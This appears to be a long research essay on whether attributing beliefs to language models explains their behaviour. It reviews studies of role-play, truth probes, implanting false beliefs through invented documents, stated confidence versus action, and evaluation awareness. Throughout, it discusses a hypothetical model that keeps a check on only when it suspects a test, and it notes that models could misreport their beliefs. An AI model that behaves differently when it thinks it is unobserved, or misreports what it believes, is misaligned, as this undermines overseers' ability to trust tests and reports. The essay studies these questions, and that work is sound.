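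We could also test the two arrangements by giving the model a document stating that files ending in a certain code occur only in tests. The code should then produce all four careful responses if a single state connects the cues to the responses, even though no training linked the code to any of them, but none if there are twenty separate links. A positive result would rule out the simplest cue explanation, but the connecting state might still be general wariness rather than a belief about tests.

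### Passing on what people wrote

A model that handles new situations sensibly might still be drawing on people's good sense. Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into bibliotechnism, the view that models transmit what people know but have no beliefs, desires or intentions themselves.

They first defend the view against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to the poet. A program that swaps the names in sentences might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has a meaning because the program took its words from people and kept the structure of a sentence that someone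 meant. A language model does something similar on a vast scale, and it would produce gibberish if developers trained it on gibberish.

A bibliotechnist can therefore say that the model left the check on because many careful engineers have written about leaving checks on. This explanation still refers to beliefs, but they are the engineers' beliefs rather than the model's.

Names that a model invents are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. When asked to choose a historical figure and write about them under a new name, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, served on the committee behind the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction against it. Starlight is evidently Robespierre, but no earlier writer had given him that name. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a picture in typed characters and name its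 parts. In that case, even the things named would be new.

On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, someone else's must do the work, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- People who rate a model's answers can't supply the intention, because a model could probably do the task before anyone had rated it.
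- The developers might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user might be a program that generates prompts at random.
- Readers are the most promising candidate, but if their understanding were enough, a frog that made a noise like "rain" before wet weather would be speaking English.

They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have attitudes, though they have some sympathy with the reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. This reply works fairly well if we only want to explain why the model printed the name, since people often make up names and a model can imitate them. But the model also kept Starlight's life consistent with Robespierre's from one sentence to the next. Something in it had to keep track of who Starlight was supposed to be, and nothing in a printing press could do this.

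### Playing a character

Another possibility is that the model is playing a character who believes the records job is a test. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth, and we wouldn't normally conclude that the model believes it.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for a difference between playing a character and believing what the character says. They had it play fifteen characters from the past and tested false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They scored the statements with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Training the model on 300 answers in a character's voice made it play the part convincingly, but raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by the statements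 14% of the time.

More thorough character training raised the statements by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift, a rise of 0.28 for false claims about historical atrocities, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious in general. A role can change little beyond what the model says, or it can also change what the model treats as true, and we can't tell which from a single statement in character.

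If the character is only a fiction, its beliefs can't cause anything. Conan Doyle's idea of what Sherlock Holmes suspected affected the words in the stories, but Holmes's suspicions themselves did not. The corresponding cause in a language model would be its representation of what the character believes, which researchers could still look for and change.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the beliefs may really belong to the character. They begin with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court, or equally well from Roberta's idea of the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. The second explanation also covers what happens when a player steps out of character. We therefore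 need only the two players' minds to explain the game, without adding minds for the queen and the bard.

Keeling and Street think language models differ because there is no Roberta behind the character. Several models may take turns producing one character, and outside conversations a model doesn't behave as if it had a psychology of its own. The character also isn't just the user's invention, in the way that Wilson, the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, is Chuck's. If Chuck and a companion disagreed about Wilson's opinions, the ball would do nothing to settle it, whereas a language model's character can reply. They accept that some characters are simple enough to explain without beliefs. If a user types only "You are a pirate", that instruction is enough to explain the nautical clichés that follow.

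There may be more behind the character than they allow. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed simulated stories and removed the assigned character at each decision to see what the model would do alone. When the choices with and without the character differed, the model was more cautious without it. That caution may belong to the helpful assistant that models play by default, so it doesn't show that there is a Roberta after all. But it does mean the model might leave the check on regardless of which character the company gave it.

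*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why role-play also makes beliefs harder to test for in models than in animals. We usually know roughly what an animal wants, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. We can also rearrange its surroundings and see how it reacts. A model's beliefs depend far more on context, and it may treat a description of a new situation as an instruction to role-play. Suppose we tell a model that its customers are real and its behaviour changes. It may now believe that they are real, or it may have begun to play a model with real customers.

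### Whose belief it is

Explaining behaviour by a belief can fail because the explanation attributes the belief to the wrong thing. A belief that belonged to the weights alone could help explain the rate of 93 in a hundred, but not why run 41 went differently from run 42. If the belief is about this particular job, whatever holds it exists only during the run.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "virtual instance" for the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate for the holder of beliefs, because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip works on many conversations at once.

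The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so nothing lasts long enough to have the beliefs we attribute to it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on them at each new step. In one experiment, Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line, which it ended with "rabbit". In the same way, a model's suspicion that its job is a test could persist through a run without appearing in the log.

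They also changed these stored results in Qwen 3 32B, an open model. After a long conversation about its own experience, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. When they altered the stored activity for its earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it suggests that the transcript alone doesn't determine which character a model plays.

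If a conversation can contain two characters in succession, each might have its own beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both this possibility and the idea that a character is a single mind present in every conversation where it appears. On the second view, the assistant in all hundred runs would be one believer, which could believe at the same moment that run 41 is a test and run 42 is a real job. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. To explain run 41, we would still have to say which of the assistant's beliefs affected its behaviour in that run.

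*This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises the objection that finding the internal cause of a trait such as sycophancy doesn't tell us where one AI mind ends and another begins. That seems right, but we can often explain an output without knowing this. For that, we need to know what would have had to be different for the model to switch the check off, and whether that difference lies in the weights, in this run or in the character.

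### What each rival predicts in the records job

Next-token prediction by itself doesn't imply whether the model will leave the check on, so no result could favour it over the belief explanation. The other three rival explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose again that the belief explanation includes a wish to look well behaved, so the model should take the shortcut more often when it thinks the job is real.

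| What researchers change | If the model believes it is in a test | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| They reword the rule about the check but keep its meaning and every sign of a test | The rate stays near 93 in 100 | **Surface cue:** the rate falls once the familiar phrase has gone |
| They keep the rule's wording but add good evidence that the customers are real | The rate falls, and the model becomes less careful in other ways too | **Surface cue:** the rate stays the same |
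| They train a similar model without any text about how AI systems behave in tests | The model can still work out from the job that someone is checking its work, and acts accordingly | **Library:** signs of a test no longer make a difference |
| They assign a different character but leave the signs of a test in place | The new character's behaviour still depends on whether the job looks like a test | **Role-play:** the behaviour depends on what the new character would believe and do |

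The second row is the hardest to interpret. If the rate stays the same, the model may be reacting to the wording of the rule, but it may also have taken the new evidence for part of the test. Researchers would then need to look at the first row too, because a model that took the evidence for part of the test should still leave the check on when they reword the rule.

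## Whether an attributed belief predicts new behaviour

Suppose an observer has read only the log line recording that the check stayed on, and infers that the model believed it was in a test. The observer hasn't yet looked at the model's closing report or at whether it kept other rules. This behaviour is held out, meaning that the observer didn't use it to decide which belief to attribute. Testing the attribution against it avoids circularity because the attribution could turn out to be wrong. For instance, if the model broke a minor rule that an examiner would notice, the observer has probably attributed the wrong belief or the wrong wish.

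Another run of the same job is held-out behaviour, but it is a poor test of an attributed belief. If the model left the check on in 93 of 100 runs, we can already say that it will probably do so again. Attributing the belief is informative only if it lets us predict better than we could from a tendency like this.

### Fixing the link from belief to action in advance

An observer also needs a rule for predicting the action from the belief. If the observer can choose the rule after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can count against the belief. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing "sufficiently bizarre or disordered beliefs and preferences". Dennett's excuses for Ella, such as the claim that she mistook the bullets for chocolates, are an example.

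Wilder adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. We can predict the sunrise to the minute without supposing that the Sun believes anything. He therefore wants to compare behaviour with a standard for how a rational agent's information, beliefs and actions should fit together, though he accepts that people don't fully meet such standards either.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the warning mathematically in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An agent sees some evidence x, doesn't know the state of the world θ, and chooses an action a. Its utility, u(a, θ), is how much it values doing a when the world is in state θ. If we let utility depend on the evidence as well, we can set u(a, θ, x) to 1 when a is the action the agent took after seeing x, and to 0 otherwise. Every agent then maximises its utility, even if it has no beliefs about θ.

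Yamin and colleagues exclude this trick by letting utility depend only on the action and the state of the world. An observer can then say that the model wants to look well behaved if the job is a test, but not that it wants to leave the check on whenever its context window contains exactly the text from run 41.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used restrictions of this kind to test whether beliefs predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the scientific domain, it read the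 materials of a survey experiment and judged whether one group of participants would give higher answers than the other.

The model answered sixteen questions about each case. Three asked how likely the uncertain thing was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions on stated terms. Four gave a threshold, for example telling the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

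Smolin and Wilder matched these terms so that they came to the same thing. If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, someone whose degree of belief in the disease is z expects to win

zr − (1 − z)

points. This is more than zero when z is above 1/(r + 1), so a bet that wins 4 points is worth taking above 20%. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

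Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief z, lies behind all its answers about a case. Without further limits this would be empty, because a number such as 0.1011001 could simply list the model's decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They therefore require the chance of a yes to rise steadily with z. For decisions with a threshold τ, they use this formula:

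logit P(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on whether its belief is above the threshold, and α measures how readily it acts in general.

Take α = 0 and β = 2 as an illustration. A belief of 0.4 has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and a threshold of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives 2.67, and squaring this, because β is 2, gives 7.1. Odds of 7.1 to 1 are a probability of 0.88. The same calculation gives the other entries:

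| Degree of belief z | Chance of acting when τ = 0.2 | Chance of acting when τ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

If β were only 0.2, a model with a belief of 0.4 would act 55% of the time at the lower threshold, and knowing its belief would hardly help us predict its behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder estimated such numbers for each model from some of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions. They then predicted the judgements from the decisions in the same way.

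For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Knowing only how often a model gives each answer would account for none of this variation, so the inferred belief is much more informative than a bare tendency. Predictions for the weaker models were much less accurate. Their decisions became more likely as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

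In these tests, the observer had already seen how the model answered the same questions in other cases. Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting answers to a kind of question the observer had never seen the model answer. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of putting a decision, for example thresholds and costs, and used it to predict answers to the third, the bets. They also fitted it in some domains and predicted answers in others, and then changed both the domain and the kind of question at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, but for weaker models they became considerably worse. An observer who had learned how a strong model acts on its beliefs about kidneys and werewolves could therefore predict how it would bet on an experiment, given some of its other answers about that experiment.

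Asking the model for a probability was usually enough. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. It predicted the weaker models' behaviour less well.

The formula also helps explain answers that seem to contradict each other. Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but declines a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking above 33%, but the model may still have the belief it stated. If α is −3 for bets and β is 2, the model becomes more likely than not to accept only when its belief is above 69%. Its belief still predicts which bets it will take, even though it is reluctant to bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when Smolin and Wilder presented the choice as a bet. The strongest model they examined for this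 came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with two numbers for each case instead of one, and with a more flexible relationship between belief and action. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

### What the belief adds to the case itself

An inferred belief could predict a model's answers well only because the same surface cue affects all of them. Suppose a model tends to recommend screening, accept bets on kidney disease and state high probabilities of it when the patient is old. Age might affect each answer directly, and the inferred belief would still predict them all. A program given only patients' profiles and the model's past answers might predict new answers just as well. Smolin and Wilder report no comparison with such a program, so we don't know how much the inferred belief improves predictions for someone who already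 has the profile.

The transfer results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since a program that had learned about patients' ages would be useless for Werewolf. But a different language model could read the game's transcript and estimate who the werewolf was. If its estimates predicted the first model's votes equally well, this would mainly show that both models draw the conclusions most competent readers would draw.

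Even this wouldn't show that the first model has no beliefs. We can predict from the weather alone that people who look out of the window will take umbrellas, even though they take them because they believe it is raining. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the case, researchers need the belief to vary while the case stays the same.

Smolin and Wilder did this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked it for a probability five times after each passage. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the passages. In a further experiment, they used twenty passages per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. Some of the answers given after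 a passage were generally better predictors of the remaining answers for that passage than answers given after a different passage were, sometimes much better.

The case description was identical throughout, so it can't account for this difference, and the inferred belief contains some information that the description lacks. In the records job, the model might suspect a test in run 41 but not in run 42, and its closing report might help us tell the two runs apart. However, every answer came after the same passage of text, whose wording may have affected each answer separately. Answers after different passages also predicted one another fairly well, as we would expect if the model's training and the case determine much of what it believes.

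These experiments differ from the records job in other ways. Smolin and Wilder asked for single decisions, and their questions made clear what the model had to judge. They also asked it to reason before most of its answers. When asked to screen patients whose risk was at least 20%, the model could estimate the risk, compare the two figures and answer. Correct predictions would then show mainly that it made similar estimates each time. The model in the records job makes many decisions in a row, and nobody asks it how likely a test is.

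Some evidence comes from longer tasks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined models that chose what to test next as results came in, and found that their stated beliefs correlated well with their choices. The models overreacted to new data, so these beliefs helped predict their behaviour even where a rational agent would have believed something else.

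Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to language models helps predict their behaviour. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. An interpretationist would regard this predictive success as most of what it takes to have a belief, but a representationalist would still ask what produced the models' answers.

### When stated confidence and action come apart

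Other researchers have found models acting against their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet up to $100 on the same events at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet the other way more than half the time. GPT-4o had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so it could evidently tell which side of a bet was better.

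The models' bets agreed with each other much more than with the models' stated confidence. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the models were supposed to value larger winnings, the direction of the bets stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of around 90%. A belief inferred from one set of bets would therefore have predicted the other set well. The bets and the stated confidence may have rested on different information, because the betting prompt included the market's probability. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely and then learns that the market probability is 20% has a reason to change its mind, although the prompt also stressed that it should bet according to its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, gave the model the same information about a case in every question.

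Pal and colleagues also let models look up the answers to trivia questions. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. Most did, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models there was almost none. When a user told models that an answer was wrong, they were only moderately more willing to give up answers they were less confident in.

How researchers measure confidence affects the results. Pal and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a figure, sometimes used its token probabilities, and sometimes counted how often it gave the same answer. Stated figures and repeated answers were about equally accurate as measures of how often the model was right. But stated figures scored 0.36 for consistency with the model's behaviour, while repeated answers scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect consistency. The comparison is somewhat biased against stated figures,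 because Pal and colleagues used them for the bets and searches but used repeated answers only when users challenged the model. They suspect that both imperfect measures and inconsistent models contribute to the gap.

Yamin and colleagues looked for information that a model uses but leaves out of its stated probability. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects all the information the model has about them, the patients it diagnoses with the disease should be no more likely to have it than the others. If they are more likely to have it, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability omits.

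Four models failed this test on all four medical tasks. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to the belief they had inferred from all sixteen answers, and found that the strongest models' decisions added little information beyond that belief. A single stated probability can thus be an incomplete report of a belief that fits the model's behaviour better. But passing such tests doesn't prove that the model holds the belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass them while deliberately misreporting what it believed.

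A harder case for belief explanations comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They let models answer or skip difficult exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and skipping cost nothing. With a confidence of c in its answer, a model should answer only if

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 91% if the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 10, and above 99% if it is 100. Yet the models almost never skipped a question, whatever the penalty. On one very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and its decisions followed the rule only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to its stated confidence and made the decisions for it, its average score relative to the penalty rose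 from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

If a model answers regardless of what it believes, its belief can't explain why it answered. It is like a model for which β is zero, because its confidence doesn't help predict whether it will answer. This would be true of GPT-5-mini if it believed many of its answers were probably wrong but wanted to answer anyway. Wang and colleagues do suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer.

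The same kind of choice can also give the opposite result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that, for every model they tested, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even though they had asked for it separately. The results are compatible, because a model may skip the questions it is least sure of and still ignore the size of the penalty. Its confidence would then predict which questions it skips, but a formula in which its threshold for answering changes with the penalty would be wrong.

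Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the loss that comes from inaccurate stated beliefs from the loss that comes from not acting on them. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, and the penalty is 4 for missing the illness and 1 for screening a healthy patient. The expected penalty is then 0.7 with screening and 1.2 without it. A model's stated belief is that the chance is 10%, which would make it better not to screen, but it screens the patient anyway. The inaccurate belief contributes a loss of 0.5 and departing from it contributes −0.5, so the total loss is zero. The stated belief therefore doesn't explain why the model made the right decision.

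Training can produce this kind of mismatch. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the models' decisions improved but their stated beliefs didn't. The models may have learned a shortcut that bypasses forming a belief. A belief attribution that accurately predicted a model's behaviour before such training might therefore fail to predict it afterwards, even if the model's stated probabilities stayed the same.

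The amount of reasoning matters too. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities outright, it reliably chose the action they implied if it could reason first, but only 87 to 90% of the time if it couldn't. This may be part of why older models and models that don't reason do worse in other studies. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

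Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as failure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to recover what models represented about the state of a game. These representations were more accurate than what the models said, but the models couldn't reliably turn either into the best move. A player can miss the best move and still be predictable, as when a weak chess player sees where all the pieces are but loses the queen in the same way every time.

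Other studies test whether models revise their beliefs correctly, which is a separate question. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' revisions with Bayes' rule, which specifies how new evidence should change a probability. The revisions were nearly correct when evidence was presented in some ways, but in others the model seemed to rely on a rule of thumb, which often improved its performance on the task. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that don't reason fail to revise their probabilities accurately, and the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules of probability.

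Such findings count against treating models as perfectly rational, but they matter less for predicting behaviour. People also state inconsistent probabilities, and we still predict what they will do from what they believe. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities didn't necessarily state probabilities that were consistent with one another.

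Differences between models, measures and tasks therefore contribute to the disagreement, but the task seems to matter most. Beliefs predict strong models' decisions well when the model has the same information each time and the instructions make clear how its belief bears on the decision. They predict decisions much less well when the model receives new information before it acts, or when training has given it a habit that overrides its beliefs.

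### Belief or acceptance

Even if one degree of belief predicted everything a model did, the model might not believe anything in the ordinary sense. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that language models have acceptances instead. In the sense the philosopher Michael Bratman used in 1992, to accept something is to treat it as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A driver who believes the fuel gauge works may still carry a spare can of fuel across a desert, acting as if the gauge didn't work. On a trip to the shops, the same driver with the same evidence would trust the gauge.

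Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while what we accept also depends on what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance, Friedman and Duede propose observing a model while changing the evidence in some contexts and the practical stakes in others. They doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, because an accepted statement may affect a model's output in many of the ways a believed one would.

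The model in the records job may only accept, rather than believe, that it is in a test. Like a careful employee, it might treat every important job as if someone were watching, without thinking that anyone is. To find out, we could vary how much harm a bad record would cause while keeping the signs of a test the same. If the model left the check on more often when the harm was greater, that alone wouldn't show acceptance, because higher stakes can change what it makes sense to do even when the belief stays the same. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the stakes change τ. We would have a sign of acceptance only if z changed as well.

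Their experiment provides some evidence on this. Its prompts described missing a sick patient as 2 to 19 times as bad as needless screening, and for the strongest models a single z predicted decisions across this range. If a model had treated patients as ill only when missing an illness was especially bad, predicting its decisions on those questions would have required a higher z than on the others. But these ratios were only figures in a prompt, and a model might respond differently to harm it took to be real.

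Some philosophers think that people's beliefs themselves vary with context, so that someone may believe one thing at work and another at home. Friedman and Duede point out that a model's beliefs could be fragmented in this way too. A belief we inferred from one kind of task might then correctly explain the model's behaviour on that kind of task but fail to predict its behaviour on another.

They judge all such experiments by whether they are what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Smolin and Wilder's experiment severely tests whether a model's answers are connected at all, because unconnected answers would be impossible to predict from one another. It tests less severely whether a belief connects them, since a model that reacted directly to each patient's age might also pass.

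Likewise, if the model in the records job kept several other rules, that would be weak evidence that it believed it was in a test, because a model that simply follows instructions would keep them too. The company could instead ask the model to forecast how many customers will answer a message about their records. A model that wants to look good has a reason to forecast accurately, so if it thinks the customers are invented, it should predict few genuine replies. A model that merely follows instructions and takes the customers to be real should predict more.

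## Whether changing the supposed belief changes the behaviour

If the model forecast few genuine replies from the customers, we would have more reason to think it believed the records job was a test. We still wouldn't know whether that belief was why it left the check on. A belief can predict behaviour without affecting it, as when strict instructions both make a job look like a test and make the model careful. To rule this out, researchers have to identify the belief without relying on the output it is meant to explain, change the belief, and see whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

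### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity. A model can't collect on a bet and may not care about money, so they trust its choices less than they would a person's. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number it computes. They propose four conditions for calling a pattern of activity belief-like, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

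- Accuracy: on questions the model should be able to answer, the pattern mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, marks a sentence and its negation differently, and also covers combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
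- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Use matters most for explanation. A car's thermometer may show the outside temperature correctly on every trip without affecting how the engine runs. A pattern of activity could likewise be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting the output. The other conditions also matter less for explaining a single output. The model may leave the check on because it wrongly believes it is in a test, and that belief would explain its behaviour even if researchers needed a different method to read its beliefs about geography. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to the people studying it.

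The use condition is also the hardest to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". Changing a belief doesn't allow such a simple prediction, because the effect also depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help an honest speaker and a deceiver equally, but lead them to say different things.

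### What a truth probe can and can't establish

A truth probe learns from the activity that known true and false sentences produce in one layer, often at the last token. It multiplies each number in this activity, a, by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts the weights, w, until the probe's probabilities fit the known answers. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. The total would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92. After training, researchers test the probe on sentences they left out.

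A successful probe has found information in the model's activity that tracks the labels, but the model may never use that information. The information also may not concern truth, because researchers have to train probes on well-settled claims, and the true ones tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify online as well.

Early truth probes ran into this problem. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein later added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, roughly chance. This happened even when the training included some other negated sentences. Another early method, which didn't use known answers, looked for activity that was logically consistent between a sentence and its negation. This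 was fragile too, because many properties besides truth are consistent in this way, such as whether most people in the West believe a sentence.

To test whether a model uses some internal activity, researchers have to alter that activity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023. They changed activity that seemed to mark a sentence as true into activity that seemed to mark it as false, then asked the model whether the sentence was true. If the model's answers get systematically worse, it was probably using that activity to judge the sentence. But a belief should affect more than the model's verdict on a sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no comprehensive tests across other tasks.

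### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also give a model a belief it didn't have and see how far the effects spread. The attribution then isn't circular, because they choose which belief to try to implant before the model produces any output. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

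The researchers compared three methods: writing persuasive instructions that presented the claim as true, editing the parts of the model that seemed to store the original fact, and training the model further on about 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, in which the claim was true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. None of these requests stated the claim, but each answer should differ if the model believes it. A second model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth, and skipped ambiguous answers.

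Both instructions and training on documents changed the model's answers to such questions, while editing mostly failed. Models trained on documents about the false law of gravity even changed their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. These results are hard to explain if the models only learned to repeat a sentence. But the invented documents also described some implications of each claim, so the models may have learned some of the answers directly. The oven software is better evidence in this respect, since writing software is very unlike continuing an article.

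Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Extra reasoning made little difference to a trained version of Qwen 3 32B. In one case, it noted that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

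The absurd claims were much less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Saying that the model believes gravity follows an inverse cube law therefore explains its solutions but wrongly predicts how it would criticise the passage. Someone who had seen only the solutions would have had no reason to expect that criticism.

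Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which in most subject areas classified an implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This happened whether they had implanted the claim by training or by instructions, although the models given instructions soon abandoned it under pressure. Such a probe's result is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep asserting the claim under pressure.

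In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tried it on the one left out. The probe recognised most of the false claims as false, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have partly relied on how normal a statement looked.

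These experiments show that something much like a belief can be a common cause of many outputs. But the belief in the records job is different. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F has that belief in every conversation, whereas it has to infer from the context window whether the records job is a test.

### Six models and a direction for "test"

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models register when someone is testing them. The models came from four families and ranged in size from 7 to 49 billion weights. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Tian Hua and others. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model that it was "talking to a real user" and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the activity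 for the evaluation version, xᵢ⁻, from the activity for the ordinary version, xᵢ⁺, and averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

The result is a direction, v, in the model's activity. A new prompt's score is how far the model's activity on that prompt lies along v, and a low score means that the prompt looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues scored prompts from an honesty benchmark and messages from real users. At the best layer of every model, the benchmark prompt scored lower than the user's message in more than 70% of randomly chosen pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the scores at some layers did worse than that.

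The score was at most weakly related to what the models wrote. Another model rated 3,000 answers from each of the six models on a scale from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers received 0. The correlation between a prompt's score and the rating of the answer never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than a randomly chosen direction could produce.

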